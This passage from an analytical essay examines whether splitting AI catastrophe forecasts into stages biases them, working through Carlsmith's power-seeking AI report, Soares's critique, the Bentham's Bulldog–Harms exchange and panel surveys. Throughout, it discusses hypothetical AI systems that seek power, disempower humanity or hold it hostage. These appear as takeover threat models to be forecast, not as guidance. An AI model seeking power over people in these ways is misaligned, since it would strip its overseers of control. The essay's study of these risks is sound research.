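The deadline is still far off, so the forecast hasn't failed. Evidence from 2026 bears most clearly on its first stage. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that nobody knew how to build the necessary algorithms, although progress was promising. Models have since kept getting better at some skilled mental work. On Bosse and colleagues' questions, Gemini 3 Pro had a Brier score of 0.134, compared with 0.149 for GPT-5 and 0.179 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. This is a reason to put the first stage's probability above 60%, but forecasting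 is only one kind of work, and these scores provide no evidence about robots, chip factories or wars.

Setting the first stage to 100% raises the total only to 0.67%. Setting the first two to 100% raises it to 1.7%, above the 1% in the title. Assuming that running costs also fall far enough raises it to 10.4%, the bottom of the judges' range. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the 16% probability that running costs fall far enough. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based that figure on the computing power of the human brain, their best guide to what an AGI would need, and on a forecast that hardware would become at most about 100 times more efficient.

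Readers can check the 10.4% in the same way that exposed the weakness in Silver's later stages. It is the probability that all the remaining stages succeed, given machines that can already think as well as people, learn faster and work for less than $25 an hour. A critic could argue that such machines would help to design robots and build factories, so the later stages deserve much higher probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that AGI would probably speed up robotics, but they doubted that AI would rapidly accelerate progress in chips, because energy efficiency is approaching physical limits. They also expected governments to react strongly to such machines. People can argue about each of these claims without settling whether multiplying stages is a fallacy.

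Even in 2043, the result may not reveal much about the method. If transformative AGI has arrived by then, that will be strong evidence against the 0.4% forecast, because a judge who said 10% will have given the outcome 25 times as much probability. If it hasn't, the 0.4% forecast will have given that result a probability of 99.6% and the judge's forecast 90%, too small a difference to show who was right. Most individual stages will also be hard to score. The 40% for fast learning, for example, applies only if someone has already invented the algorithms.

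The 0.4% is also not an upper limit on the risk of an AI catastrophe. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that an AI system might need to perform an exceptional task only once, such as designing a virus that kills everyone, in which case its running costs would hardly matter. An analyst who used their figure as the first stage of a misalignment estimate would leave out this route to catastrophe.

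## Two disputed estimates of misalignment risk

Some writers have estimated the risk of misalignment itself in stages. Staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, have criticized two of these estimates as examples of the multiple-stage fallacy. Joe Carlsmith gave the first, 5%, in 2021. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave the second, 2.6%, in a review of a book by Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares.

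### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that by 2070 AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. The report's premises concern AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power (such as science or military strategy), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

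| Premise, given the earlier ones | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
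| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The second premise is about systems with all three properties, so the remaining 20% covers worlds where companies build plenty of AI but use collections of specialised tools for the work. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because he set a modest standard for alignment, which a system meets if it wouldn't seek power in the situations it actually encounters. He thought full alignment would be very hard, but he was much less sure that this weaker kind would be. On the fifth premise, he pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is very far from the end of human control.

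Carlsmith was unsure of the total. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the premises. Raising the first premise to 100% would bring the total only to 7.9%. Only the two premises at 40% could bring the total to 10% on their own, and either would have to rise to about 78%. Smaller increases across all six premises would also be enough, since raising their geometric mean from 61% to 68% would give 10%.

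### The same risk in three premises

Carlsmith had expected the objection, and cited both Yudkowsky's charge and Kaufman's reply. He listed Yudkowsky's three faults as possible biases in his own estimate. He accepted that the catastrophe could happen even if one of his premises is false, which makes the 5% a lower bound, and said he would probably add a percentage point or two for this. But he warned that a direct forecast, or an argument with very few premises, can hide how many things have to happen.

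In an appendix, he reduced the six premises to three. He assigned 65% to APS systems becoming feasible, 35% to alignment being much harder than building misaligned systems that look attractive, and 20% to deployed misaligned systems taking enough power from humans to cause an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, which he rounded to 5%. His 35% is lower than the 40% in the long version because the short version doesn't assume strong incentives, and without them fewer misaligned systems would look worth deploying.

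The two versions are nearly consistent. In the long version, strong incentives and hard alignment have a joint probability of 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%. The short version's 35% for hard alignment therefore leaves 3 points for hard alignment without strong incentives, which implies a 15% chance of hard alignment when strong incentives are absent. Any scenario that satisfies all six premises also satisfies the three, so the short version should come out at 5.1% or more. It comes out lower, but his rounding easily explains the difference.

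This agreement is poor evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because Carlsmith had tried to make his figures consistent. He doubted that the exercise did much to remove framing effects, since he was used to thinking in terms of six premises. Estimates from people new to the premises provide a better test, and reviewers and superforecasters have since given their own.

He also restated both versions as claims that things will go well. The six premises became six ways to avoid the catastrophe, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%, each given that the earlier ways had failed. Together they give about a 95% chance of avoiding it. He wanted to catch readers who put a low probability on any claim because they think it virtuous to be sceptical.

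### Soares's charge

While the report was still a draft, a commenter on its Effective Altruism Forum post, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy was the difference in method that led them and Carlsmith to different estimates. Carlsmith replied that they more likely disagreed about the premises themselves. The commenter also worried that effective altruists (people who use evidence to try to do as much good as possible) tend to understate AI risk in their public writing.

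Soares made the charge at greater length in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. If someone splits an argument into n stages and tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each, the total will tend toward 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.5% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. Soares worried that the probabilities in the report came mostly from this habit.

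The match with the geometric mean is weak evidence. A forecaster with the habit would get 1.5% from the long version and 12.5% from the short one, whereas Carlsmith got about 5% from both. He had adjusted them to agree, but his individual figures don't fit the habit well either. A forecaster reluctant to sound certain might lower a 95% estimate to 70%, but not to 40%.

Correcting for the pull toward the middle gives the same result. Dividing the log-odds of each figure by 0.7, as for the invented judge, raises Carlsmith's six-premise total only from 5.1% to 5.6%, because it raises four of the figures but lowers the two 40% figures. It cuts his three-premise total from 4.6% to 2.5%. So if 5% is much too low, reluctance to give high probabilities is not the main reason. The 40% figures may be too low given the earlier premises, there may be many routes to catastrophe that the premises don't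 cover, or Carlsmith may simply be wrong about AI.

### Which side gets the conjunctions

Soares thought the positive versions did not answer his objection. Carlsmith's case for survival is a list of alternative ways to survive. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each item will push the total probability of survival toward 63/64 with six items and 7/8 with three. Soares was therefore not reassured when a 5% chance of catastrophe became a 95% chance of survival. He feared the answer depended on which outcome Carlsmith had chosen to describe as a chain of necessary steps.

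Soares also wanted forecasters to work out the chain of conditions for survival, and he gave an example. In his example, humanity is alive in 2070 only if people have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem of alignment is pretty easy, and researchers take alignment seriously and work on it competently. Moderate probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these conditions give a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers.

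Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that it depends on whether people really need all three conditions. They might survive with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might manage an easy version of the problem. If people would survive in every case where all three conditions hold and in 30% of the other cases, the chance of survival is 46% rather than 22.5%. The survival chain is a lower bound for the same reason as Carlsmith's own 5%, and each extra condition that people could survive without makes the bound looser.

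### How conjunctive an argument really is

Carlsmith's general reply, printed with Soares's comments, is that arguments have a "true conjunctiveness" which a good breakdown captures. He gives the example of a prediction that someone will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, get struck by lightning during a shark attack, which he thinks should be split into stages and their probabilities multiplied. Other predictions need fewer stages, so neither "always split" nor "never split" is good advice. If one underlying fact drives several stages, he would make it a separate stage. For Silver's forecast, he would ask how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner, then add the chance that he won without being one.

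He thought three premises was close to the minimum, since even the intuitive case for AI risk has at least two: someone builds the AI, and everyone dies as a result. People can be separately uncertain about whether advanced AI arrives by 2070, whether alignment is a hard problem, and whether humanity fails to solve it. He didn't accept that he had stretched the argument to lower the estimate by using three premises. This seems right about the short version, but he may still have judged the second and third premises without fully taking the first into account.

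Soares agreed that some arguments are more conjunctive than others, but he thought Carlsmith had treated survival as something that could happen in any of several ways, when it is more naturally seen as requiring several things to all go right. He thought multiplying probabilities can work only for someone who is good at making the conditional probabilities extreme enough, and he saw no sign of that skill in the report.

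Carlsmith argued that his premises cover most of the risk, because nearly every scenario for an AI catastrophe includes advanced systems, huge damage and the loss of human control. The exceptions he could think of were cases where incentives are weak, or where alignment is easy and people fail anyway. He didn't believe these made up close to half of the risk. Even if they did, the correct figure would be only twice the product of the premises' probabilities, or about 10%. Soares put some weight on developers deploying a dangerous system by accident, and on a catastrophe happening even though one of the premises fails in a surprising way, but he gave no figure for either.

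### The gap between 5% and 77%

Soares also assigned his own probabilities to both versions. He started with the three premises, then chose figures for the six off the cuff, to the nearest 5%, to see how much the longer list would lower his answer.

| Premise, given the earlier ones | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 100% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 90% |
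| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 95% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| **All six premises** | **5.1%** | **69%** |
| **Three-premise version** | **4.6%** | **77%** |

Doubling the number of premises lowered Soares's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 8 percentage points, while his estimate on the short version is 72 points higher than Carlsmith's. Percentage points can mislead near 0% and 100%, but the disagreement between the two is also the larger effect when measured in odds. Doubling the premises lowered Soares's odds of catastrophe by a factor of about 1.5, while his odds on the short version are about 70 times Carlsmith's.

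Splitting could lower an estimate by more than these 8 points. Soares had just explained the fallacy and was guarding against it, but he still suspected that all his figures were too low. Both of his totals come from multiplying, so comparing them doesn't show how far either would be from a direct estimate. For a less wary forecaster who gave every premise 50%, splitting would cut the total by a factor of eight. But Carlsmith's answer doesn't rise when he uses fewer premises, so most of the gap between him and Soares must come from their different beliefs about AI.

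Carlsmith and Soares roughly agree on how likely APS systems are to exist. If they do, the chance of catastrophe is 7% in Carlsmith's short version and 90% in Soares's. Soares doubted that anyone could build a deeply deferential AI system in time, because he thought researchers were nowhere near the mastery of AI internals it would require. Most of his hope for survival came from the possibility that AI would take longer than he expected.

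They also disagreed about warnings. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and people to react to them. Soares thought that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so developers might pass through that range too quickly for a warning to occur. He added that Covid-19 had been a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, yet he predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, and thought that a rogue AI that killed 50 million people would lead to a worldwide backlash and research bans.

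One of Carlsmith's concessions does concern the fallacy. He had been considering raising the fifth premise, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses power may overlap more than his 40% allowed. He was thus admitting that he may not have updated enough on the fourth premise. Raising the fifth to 60% would have increased his total by about half, from 5.1% to 7.7%, but that change is small relative to the gap.

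One of the main candidates he considered for a factor that could connect all the premises was that "Eliezer is right about stuff in general". He also suggested a different two-stage argument, in which a forecaster estimates the chance of advanced AI by 2070 and then the chance that MIRI's researchers are right about what follows. Someone who gave Soares's figures a 10% chance of being right and otherwise accepted Carlsmith's six would arrive at 11.5%. About 60% of that would come from the possibility that Soares is right. Deferring to Soares by this modest amount therefore changes the 5% more than any of the reformulations did.

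### The five stages of Bentham's Bulldog

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone built superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) with methods like today's, it would kill everyone. Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*. He listed five things that could prevent the catastrophe and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had failed.

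| What could prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does | Risk remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough | 70% | 27% |
| Researchers solve alignment in other ways | 70% | 8.1% |
| Near misses lead people to shut AI down | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI turns out to be unable to kill or disempower everyone | 20% | 2.6% |

He thought the 2.6% meant that a reader was much more likely to die from misaligned AI than in a car accident, and he called this insane. His estimate has no deadline, unlike Carlsmith's. He had first put the last obstacle at 30%, which gives a total of 2.3%, but he lowered the 30% after learning that people might soon be able to run advanced models on a personal computer.

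He argued against the book's view that catastrophe is nearly certain by noting that even a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of five stages gives only a 59% chance of catastrophe, and an 80% chance at each gives about one in three. The arithmetic is correct, and someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 95% must think each stage is about 99% likely to go wrong, given that the earlier ones did. But the arithmetic isn't evidence that 99% is too high.

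A commenter under the review objected that mistakes in the five 90% figures would be correlated, and asked why the Bulldog combined them as if they were independent. He hadn't, because his figures were conditional. But readers who put each stage at "about 90%" separately can't just multiply. Five stages that each have a 90% chance on their own can have a joint probability anywhere from 50% to 90%, depending on how they are related. Multiplying gives 59%, near the bottom of that range. A reader who is unsure whether the right conditional figure is 80% or 100% at every stage should average the two products, which gives 66%.

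In a footnote, the Bulldog defended his estimate against the charge that it commits the multiple-stage fallacy. He accepted that the error is real, but he thought people also make the opposite mistake of not multiplying at all. He had explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because Trump was very likely to survive the remaining stages once he had survived three, while misaligned AI that no warning has stopped would come nowhere near guaranteeing that everyone dies.

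### Double counting

Harms replied that the Bulldog had committed all three faults Yudkowsky described. His best evidence is about updating, because there he examined the Bulldog's reasons as well as the numbers. The second stage covers alignment through ordinary training, which the Bulldog called RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers). The third stage is supposed to assume that this training has failed. Yet the Bulldog's reasons for optimism at that stage included developers' ability to direct an AI system's drives through reinforcement learning and to train it in many environments. Harms objected that these methods had already failed by that point.

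Harms suggested merging the two stages and giving alignment a 91% chance of working. This leaves the total unchanged, since 0.3 × 0.3 already gave a 9% chance of failure, but it helps check the two 70% figures. A person who readily says 70% twice may hesitate to say 91% once, and if so, at least one of the two figures was too high. If the third stage's figure were 50% instead of 70%, the total would rise from 2.6% to 4.3%.

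A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, the LessWrong version of Harms's essay, pointed out that the Bulldog seemed to use "RLHF" to mean current alignment methods in general. Harms accepted that much of his attack on the second stage might then fail, although another commenter thought the Bulldog used the term inconsistently. The broader reading helps the Bulldog's 70% at the second stage, because better methods than plain RLHF would count toward it. But it worsens the overlap with the third stage, because more of the techniques listed there would already have been tried without success.

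### Splitting the warning stage

Harms wrote that the fourth safeguard works only if the AI is scary, people notice, they band together to stop it, they win, and they then ban the technology more or less permanently. He quoted the Bulldog's remark that five stages with an 80% chance each have about a one-in-three chance of all happening, and called the 60% estimate for this safeguard wildly overconfident. Replacing 60% with one in three raises the Bulldog's total to 4.4%.

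Harms made survival look less likely by splitting it into five conditions, just as he had accused the Bulldog of doing with catastrophe. The conditions are closely related. For example, an incident frightening enough to unite governments would also be hard to miss, so 80% for each condition may be too low once the earlier ones hold. To keep his 60% for a shutdown, the Bulldog would need an average of about 90% per condition, which is high but not absurd. However, in the text of his review he gave the shutdown only "around coinflip odds", and 50% would put his total risk estimate at 3.2%.

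Another commenter under Harms's essay thought the move was a logical mistake, because the negation of a chain is a list of alternatives. This is true of the whole argument, but one of those alternatives can itself be a chain. The Bulldog's fourth stage is a single route to survival that needs several things to go right, and a forecaster who judges it in one step can easily overrate it, as the experiments on combined events found people tend to do.

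The Bulldog cited nuclear power as a precedent, which he said people shut down after Chernobyl. Harms answered sarcastically that nuclear plants are still running and that companies are building more. Harms expected governments to respond to an AI disaster by closing civilian projects and spending heavily on their own. He would also count any ban under the first stage, since nobody builds superintelligence if it is banned in time. The Bulldog had already listed a possible global ban among his reasons for the 10% at that stage.

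### Uncertainty at every stage

Harms's charge is weakest on the claim that the Bulldog's stage estimates are pulled toward 50%. The Bulldog's total of 2.6% is slightly lower than the 3.1% that comes from giving all five stages 50%, so such a pull would have made the total too high. Correcting for it by dividing each stage's log-odds by 0.7 lowers the total to 1.6%.

The fault does appear in a different part of the review. The Bulldog admitted that people he respects give estimates from 10% to about a third, and that such disagreement should raise a low estimate more than lower it. He answered that an outside view, a judgement based on general considerations rather than details, leaves considerable uncertainty at every step, so the total still ends up near his own estimate. In a footnote, he imagined someone who finds the details too hard, assigns 50% to each of five steps, and multiplies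 them to get 3.1%.

That number comes entirely from the choice of five stages. Harms proposed two stages: whether anyone builds superintelligence, and whether things turn out fine if they do. Someone who knows just as little and says 50% to each gets 25%. Soares's argument about 1 in 2ⁿ applies much better here than it does to Carlsmith, because here the forecaster does give every stage one half. The Bulldog could instead have taken an outside view of the whole outcome. If he had given a 10% chance that the people who say a third are right, and otherwise kept his own figure, he would have got 5.7%.

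### Other routes, and the 8%

Harms also listed routes to disaster that the five stages leave out. A single rogue superintelligent system might hold humanity hostage with a weapon even if most others are aligned. People might lose power gradually as AI systems outcompete them, without anyone deciding to fight. The Bulldog had considered adding a stage for unforeseen reasons why the catastrophe might not happen, but decided against it. Giving that stage a 90% probability would have cut his total to 2.3%.

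Repairing the format can raise the 2.6% considerably without bringing it near the book's conclusion. With 50% at the third stage and one in three at the fourth, the total is 7.3%. Harms thinks that anyone who puts the risk below 5%, given that someone builds superintelligence, is overconfident or uninformed. Under that condition, the Bulldog's original figures give 2.9% and the repaired ones give 8%. Removing both alignment stages, as if every attempt at alignment were sure to fail, still gives only 29%. Reaching near-certainty also requires rejecting the Bulldog's views on warnings and on what AI could do, however many stages there are.

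Harms named misuse as another missing route, since a malicious person could direct an aligned superintelligence to do something terrible. The Bulldog had treated this separately in his review, putting the chance that AI "will be used to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways" at about 8%, roughly three times his 2.6% for misalignment. He stated the 8% as a single number, without splitting it into stages as he had the 2.6%, which he reached through five.

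The difference in format could explain part of that ratio. The invented judge, with her multiplier of 0.7, would report a true risk of 3.0% as 8% when she estimates it directly, and a true risk of 1.6% as 2.6% when she uses the Bulldog's five stages. The true risks would then differ by a factor of 1.9 instead of 3.1. Double counting among the alignment stages would narrow the difference further. But the Bulldog may have had good reasons to think misuse more likely, and because he gave no stages for the 8%, readers can't check it the way Harms checked the 2.6%.

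## Panels that answered stage by stage

Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog each judged stages they had chosen themselves. Other people have since answered Carlsmith's six questions, and some also gave an overall probability. If splitting a scenario into stages makes estimates too low, as critics charge, then multiplying a person's six answers should give a lower probability than the same person would give directly. The existing panels come close to testing this, but nobody on them is known to have made the direct estimate first.

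### The reviewers and the superforecasters

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. Their overall estimates run from 0.00002% (the philosopher David Thorstad) to 77% (Soares), with a median just under 3%. Open Philanthropy's questionnaire, *Alignment report reviewer questions*, asked for the probability of each premise given the earlier ones. It then showed reviewers Carlsmith's own six figures and his 5% total before asking for their overall probability of a catastrophe in which all six premises hold.

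Open Philanthropy also recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a forecasting company, for a review by superforecasters. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023). In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, filled in nearly the same survey on their own. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could revise their answers in a final round in May 2023.

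| Premise, given the earlier ones | Median, September 2022 | Median, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| **Product of the medians** | **0.9%** | **0.2%** |
| **Median overall answer** | **0.3%** | **1%** |

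By May, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, for which their medians multiply to 42%, twice his figure. Their medians for the last three multiply to 0.5%, about a fiftieth of his figure. Carlsmith thinks the final premise is largely a matter of ethics rather than forecasting, but using his 95% for it would raise the superforecasters' product for all six premises only to 0.5%.

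Both median overall answers are below 1.6%, the total from giving every stage 50%, so the pull toward the middle can't explain why they are this low. If they are too low, a likelier reason is that the superforecasters didn't update enough on the assumed trillion dollars of damage when judging whether humanity would lose power.

### People's own totals

Nine of the twelve reviewers gave a figure for all six premises and for the total. For eight of them, the total matches the product of the six figures, apart from rounding. The same is true of 13 of the 17 superforecasters who gave clear numbers throughout in September 2022.

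At least some of these people simply reported the product of their answers, so this agreement is not evidence that multiplying is harmless. One reviewer, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that his answers "imply a probability of .4%". In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland explicitly multiplied his six figures to get 30%.

Five people gave a total that clearly differs from their product:

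| Person | Product of own stages | Own total |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo (reviewer) | 44% | 65% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Superforecaster, non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |

Four of the five totals are higher than the product, as Yudkowsky would predict. But most panelists used the product as their total, so the five are a small and probably unusual group. Kokotajlo had raised the multiple-stage fallacy in his review and also argued for deferring at least a little to pessimists. His 65% may therefore be a deliberate correction, and it may include catastrophes that don't fit the six premises.

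The two largest gaps could come from misreading the questions. Expert 4 answered the last three with 7%, 5% and 6%, then gave a total of 5%. Those answers look like overall probabilities of damage, loss of power and catastrophe, rather than the probability of each given the one before. Expert 9's 40%, 15% and 10%, with a total of 15%, could have the same explanation. If so, both experts made the mistake Yudkowsky warns about, failing to condition each answer on the stage before. Anyone who had only expert 4's stage answers and multiplied them would have put the expert's estimate about 700 times too low.

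Experts 4 and 9 also account for the gap between the superforecasters' average total and average product. Across all 17, the average total is 2.8% and the average product is 1.7%. Without those two, the averages are 1.8% and 1.9%.

In its survey, Good Judgment did ask forecasters about the fallacy, including whether multiplying gave a significantly different answer from the one they would have given directly, and in which direction. Carlsmith's post gives no tally of the replies. They would be weak evidence anyway, because forecasters had already worked through all six stages and were told just before answering that stages might push estimates down.

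The superforecasters also answered two broader questions. They gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrives by then, a 6% chance that loss of control over it leads to extinction or drastically curtails humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying these medians gives 2.4%, twelve times the product of the six stage medians. Having two stages instead of six may explain some of the difference, but the later deadline also allows another 130 years for things to go wrong. The questions also define the technology differently, judging by the panel's 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI.

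### Complaints about the questions

Some reviewers thought the format made the stages hard to judge. Garfinkel found it difficult to separate the fourth premise from the fifth. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic or a policy that slows growth, and some of these would require much more frightening AI than others. He would rather have skipped the fourth premise and estimated the chance of permanent disempowerment directly. His answers of 50% and 30% imply 15% for both together, but he didn't give a direct estimate to compare with this.

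Lifland thought the six premises probably lowered the estimates of Carlsmith, his reviewers and his readers, because they lead people to ask whether a particular AI system, or group of systems, will take over. He thought people should instead ask how humanity could reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that takes over. He compared this to planning a board game around positions from which a player can expect to win. If many developers could each build a system that takes over, one safe system doesn't end the danger, and very high probabilities of failure may be reasonable even though they feel overconfident.

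Carlsmith agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for such a state. But he thought a forecast of reaching a good future would have to cover much more than misalignment, including people misusing aligned AI and catastrophes unrelated to AI. This complicates any comparison with misuse, because a long list of conditions for a good future could make the risk look large when only part of it would come from misalignment.

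Lifland also put the chance of any AI-mediated existential catastrophe at 35 to 40%, compared with his 30% for the six premises together. Scenarios that satisfy all six premises therefore make up between three quarters and six sevenths of his total. The rest could include misuse as well as misalignment that the premises missed, because the broader estimate covers any AI-mediated catastrophe.

### Multiplying first or averaging first

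In the table of medians, the product of the stage medians was three times the median overall answer in September 2022 and a fifth of it in May 2023. The median for each stage may come from a different person, so the product needn't resemble any one person's estimate. The gaps therefore don't show that anyone's stage answers were inconsistent with their overall answer.

The same 17 people's stage answers from September 2022 can produce very different totals:

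| Method | Total |
|---|---|
| Multiply each person's stages, then take the median | 0.2% |
| Take the mean of each stage, then multiply | 1.0% |
| Take the median of each stage, then multiply | 1.2% |
| Multiply each person's stages, then take the mean | 1.7% |

Eleven of the 17 respondents gave at least one stage a probability of 10% or less, which is enough to make the product of their answers small. But they doubted different stages, so the few very low answers at any one stage had little effect on its median. Multiplying the stage medians therefore gives a probability five times higher than the median of the respondents' own products.

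Means behave differently. Suppose one person gives each of two stages 90% and another gives each 10%. Their products are 81% and 1%, with an average of 41%. Averaging each stage first gives 50% and 50%, which multiply to 25%. For two stages x and y, the rule is

average of xy = (average of x) × (average of y) + covariance of x and y.

The covariance is positive when people who give one stage a high probability tend to give the other a high one too, and negative when they tend to give it a low one. If the first person had said 90% and 10%, and the second 10% and 90%, each person's product would be 9%, but the stage averages would still multiply to 25%.

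As in the two-worlds example, a reader who trusts both people equally should multiply each person's answers together and then average the two results. Averaging a panel's answers at each stage and then multiplying those averages can therefore give too low a total, even if every panelist conditioned perfectly.

### Whether pessimists are pessimistic throughout

AronT converted the invited reviewers' answers to log-odds and calculated the correlation between each pair of stages. Of the 15 correlations among the six stages, 13 were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of at least 13 being positive would have been only 0.4%.

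AronT listed several reasons to put almost no weight on this. The correlations aren't independent, since each stage appears in five pairs. A result that is unlikely by chance doesn't by itself make AronT's explanation likely. AronT also doubted that the post would have included the result if it had pointed the other way.

The data are also limited. AronT left out one of the twelve reviewers and had to fill in several answers for Soares, who had combined some of the premises. For example, AronT converted Soares's 95% for the last three premises together into about 98% for each. Including someone so pessimistic at every stage in a sample of eleven tends to make the correlations more positive.

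The pattern doesn't appear among the superforecasters. Among the 17 with complete answers, seven of the 15 correlations are positive and eight are negative, so there is no sign that superforecasters who expected trouble at one stage generally expected it at the others. This check isn't an exact repeat of AronT's, because it uses percentages instead of log-odds. Some people answered 0% or 100%, which have no finite log-odds.

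Even a strong correlation between people wouldn't show that any of them had failed to update. A confident pessimist might give every stage 90% and a confident optimist 30%, both for good reasons and both conditioning correctly. Their answers would be perfectly correlated, but the format wouldn't bias either product. Conversely, if everyone started with the same views and updated too little, they would all give the same answers, leaving no differences to correlate. To find out whether someone updates enough, a researcher would have to ask the same person about a late stage before and after she supposes that the earlier ones have happened.

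### "Dissolving AI Risk"

The choice of average matters most in "Dissolving AI Risk", a 2022 essay by the Effective Altruism Forum writer Froolow. Froolow entered it in a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that offered prizes for arguments that changed its estimates of AI risk. Froolow surveyed 42 people on Carlsmith's stages, then simulated many forecasts by drawing an answer for each stage and multiplying the answers.

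The risk was below 1% in about a third of the simulated forecasts and above 35% in 7.6% of them. Froolow's summary figure was 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds (the nth root of the product of the odds from n forecasts, converted back into a probability). Froolow concluded that people are more likely to live in a low-risk world than a high-risk one, and that a single number does not show this.

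The ordinary average of the same simulated forecasts is 9.65%, six times as high. A commenter argued that this is the figure to act on. If someone thinks the risk of an event is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, its overall probability is 25%. She should accept a bet that wins $80 if the event happens and loses $20 if it doesn't, because that bet is worth taking at any probability above 20%. If she used the geometric mean of the odds, which gives only about 9%, she would wrongly turn it down.

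Another commenter defended the geometric mean as a sensible default for combining forecasts from equally well-informed people, which is closer to what a survey provides. Froolow also somewhat preferred it, but thought the spread of the forecasts mattered more than either average. The first commenter seems right if we treat the simulated forecasts as possible worlds, as Froolow's conclusion does.

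The first commenter also doubted that the spread is very informative by itself. Suppose someone has a 10% chance of drawing a dangerous ball from a set of urns. She could describe this as an even chance of facing a 9.9% or a 10.1% risk, or as a 10% chance of facing a 99.1% risk and a 90% chance of facing a 0.1% risk. Under the second description she very probably faces a low risk, but the overall risk is still 10%. Which description is useful depends on what she can change. If she can influence which urn she draws from, she can do the most good by reducing the small chance of drawing from a terrible one.

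Another problem with drawing each stage separately is that one simulated forecast can combine a pessimist's answer to one question with an optimist's answer to the next. With independent draws, the average of the products equals the product of the average answers, apart from sampling error, so the result doesn't reflect any tendency for the same people to be pessimistic throughout. Froolow found some clustering in the survey. Ten of the 42 people gave at least one probability below 10%, and five of those gave more than one. Froolow thought this was more than chance would produce but not enough to change the conclusion. Keeping each person's answers together would probably raise the 9.65%, because the average would then include the covariances between stages.

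Both the 1.6% and the 9.65% come entirely from stage answers, so they can't be used to test whether answering in stages lowers people's estimates. They do show that two analysts could agree on every answer in a survey and still publish totals that differ by a factor of six.

### More recent panels

Nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 panel that asked about AI catastrophe both directly and in stages. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) compared groups of people rather than question formats. Specialists in its tournament were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI, and four months of discussion moved neither side much. A participant commenting on Carlsmith's post said people had barely argued in at least one subgroup, so the lasting disagreement may be weak evidence of how either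 side would respond to a careful argument.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 that comes somewhat closer. Forecasters answered many of the questions under specific scenarios for AI progress, which helps to isolate the extra risk from rapid progress. If a panel also estimated the probability of each scenario and the overall risk directly, a researcher could check whether the weighted average of the conditional answers matched the direct estimate. That would test whether people handle a single condition consistently, but errors that build up over six stages might be too small to notice over one.

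## How published misuse estimates are split into stages

Bentham's Bulldog put misuse at 8% without giving any stages, but other analysts have split misuse into more stages than Carlsmith used for misalignment. Their estimates are of either total risk or added risk. Total risk is the chance that people cause a certain kind of disaster, whether or not AI helps them. Added risk is the part of that total that would not exist without AI.

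### Total risk and added risk

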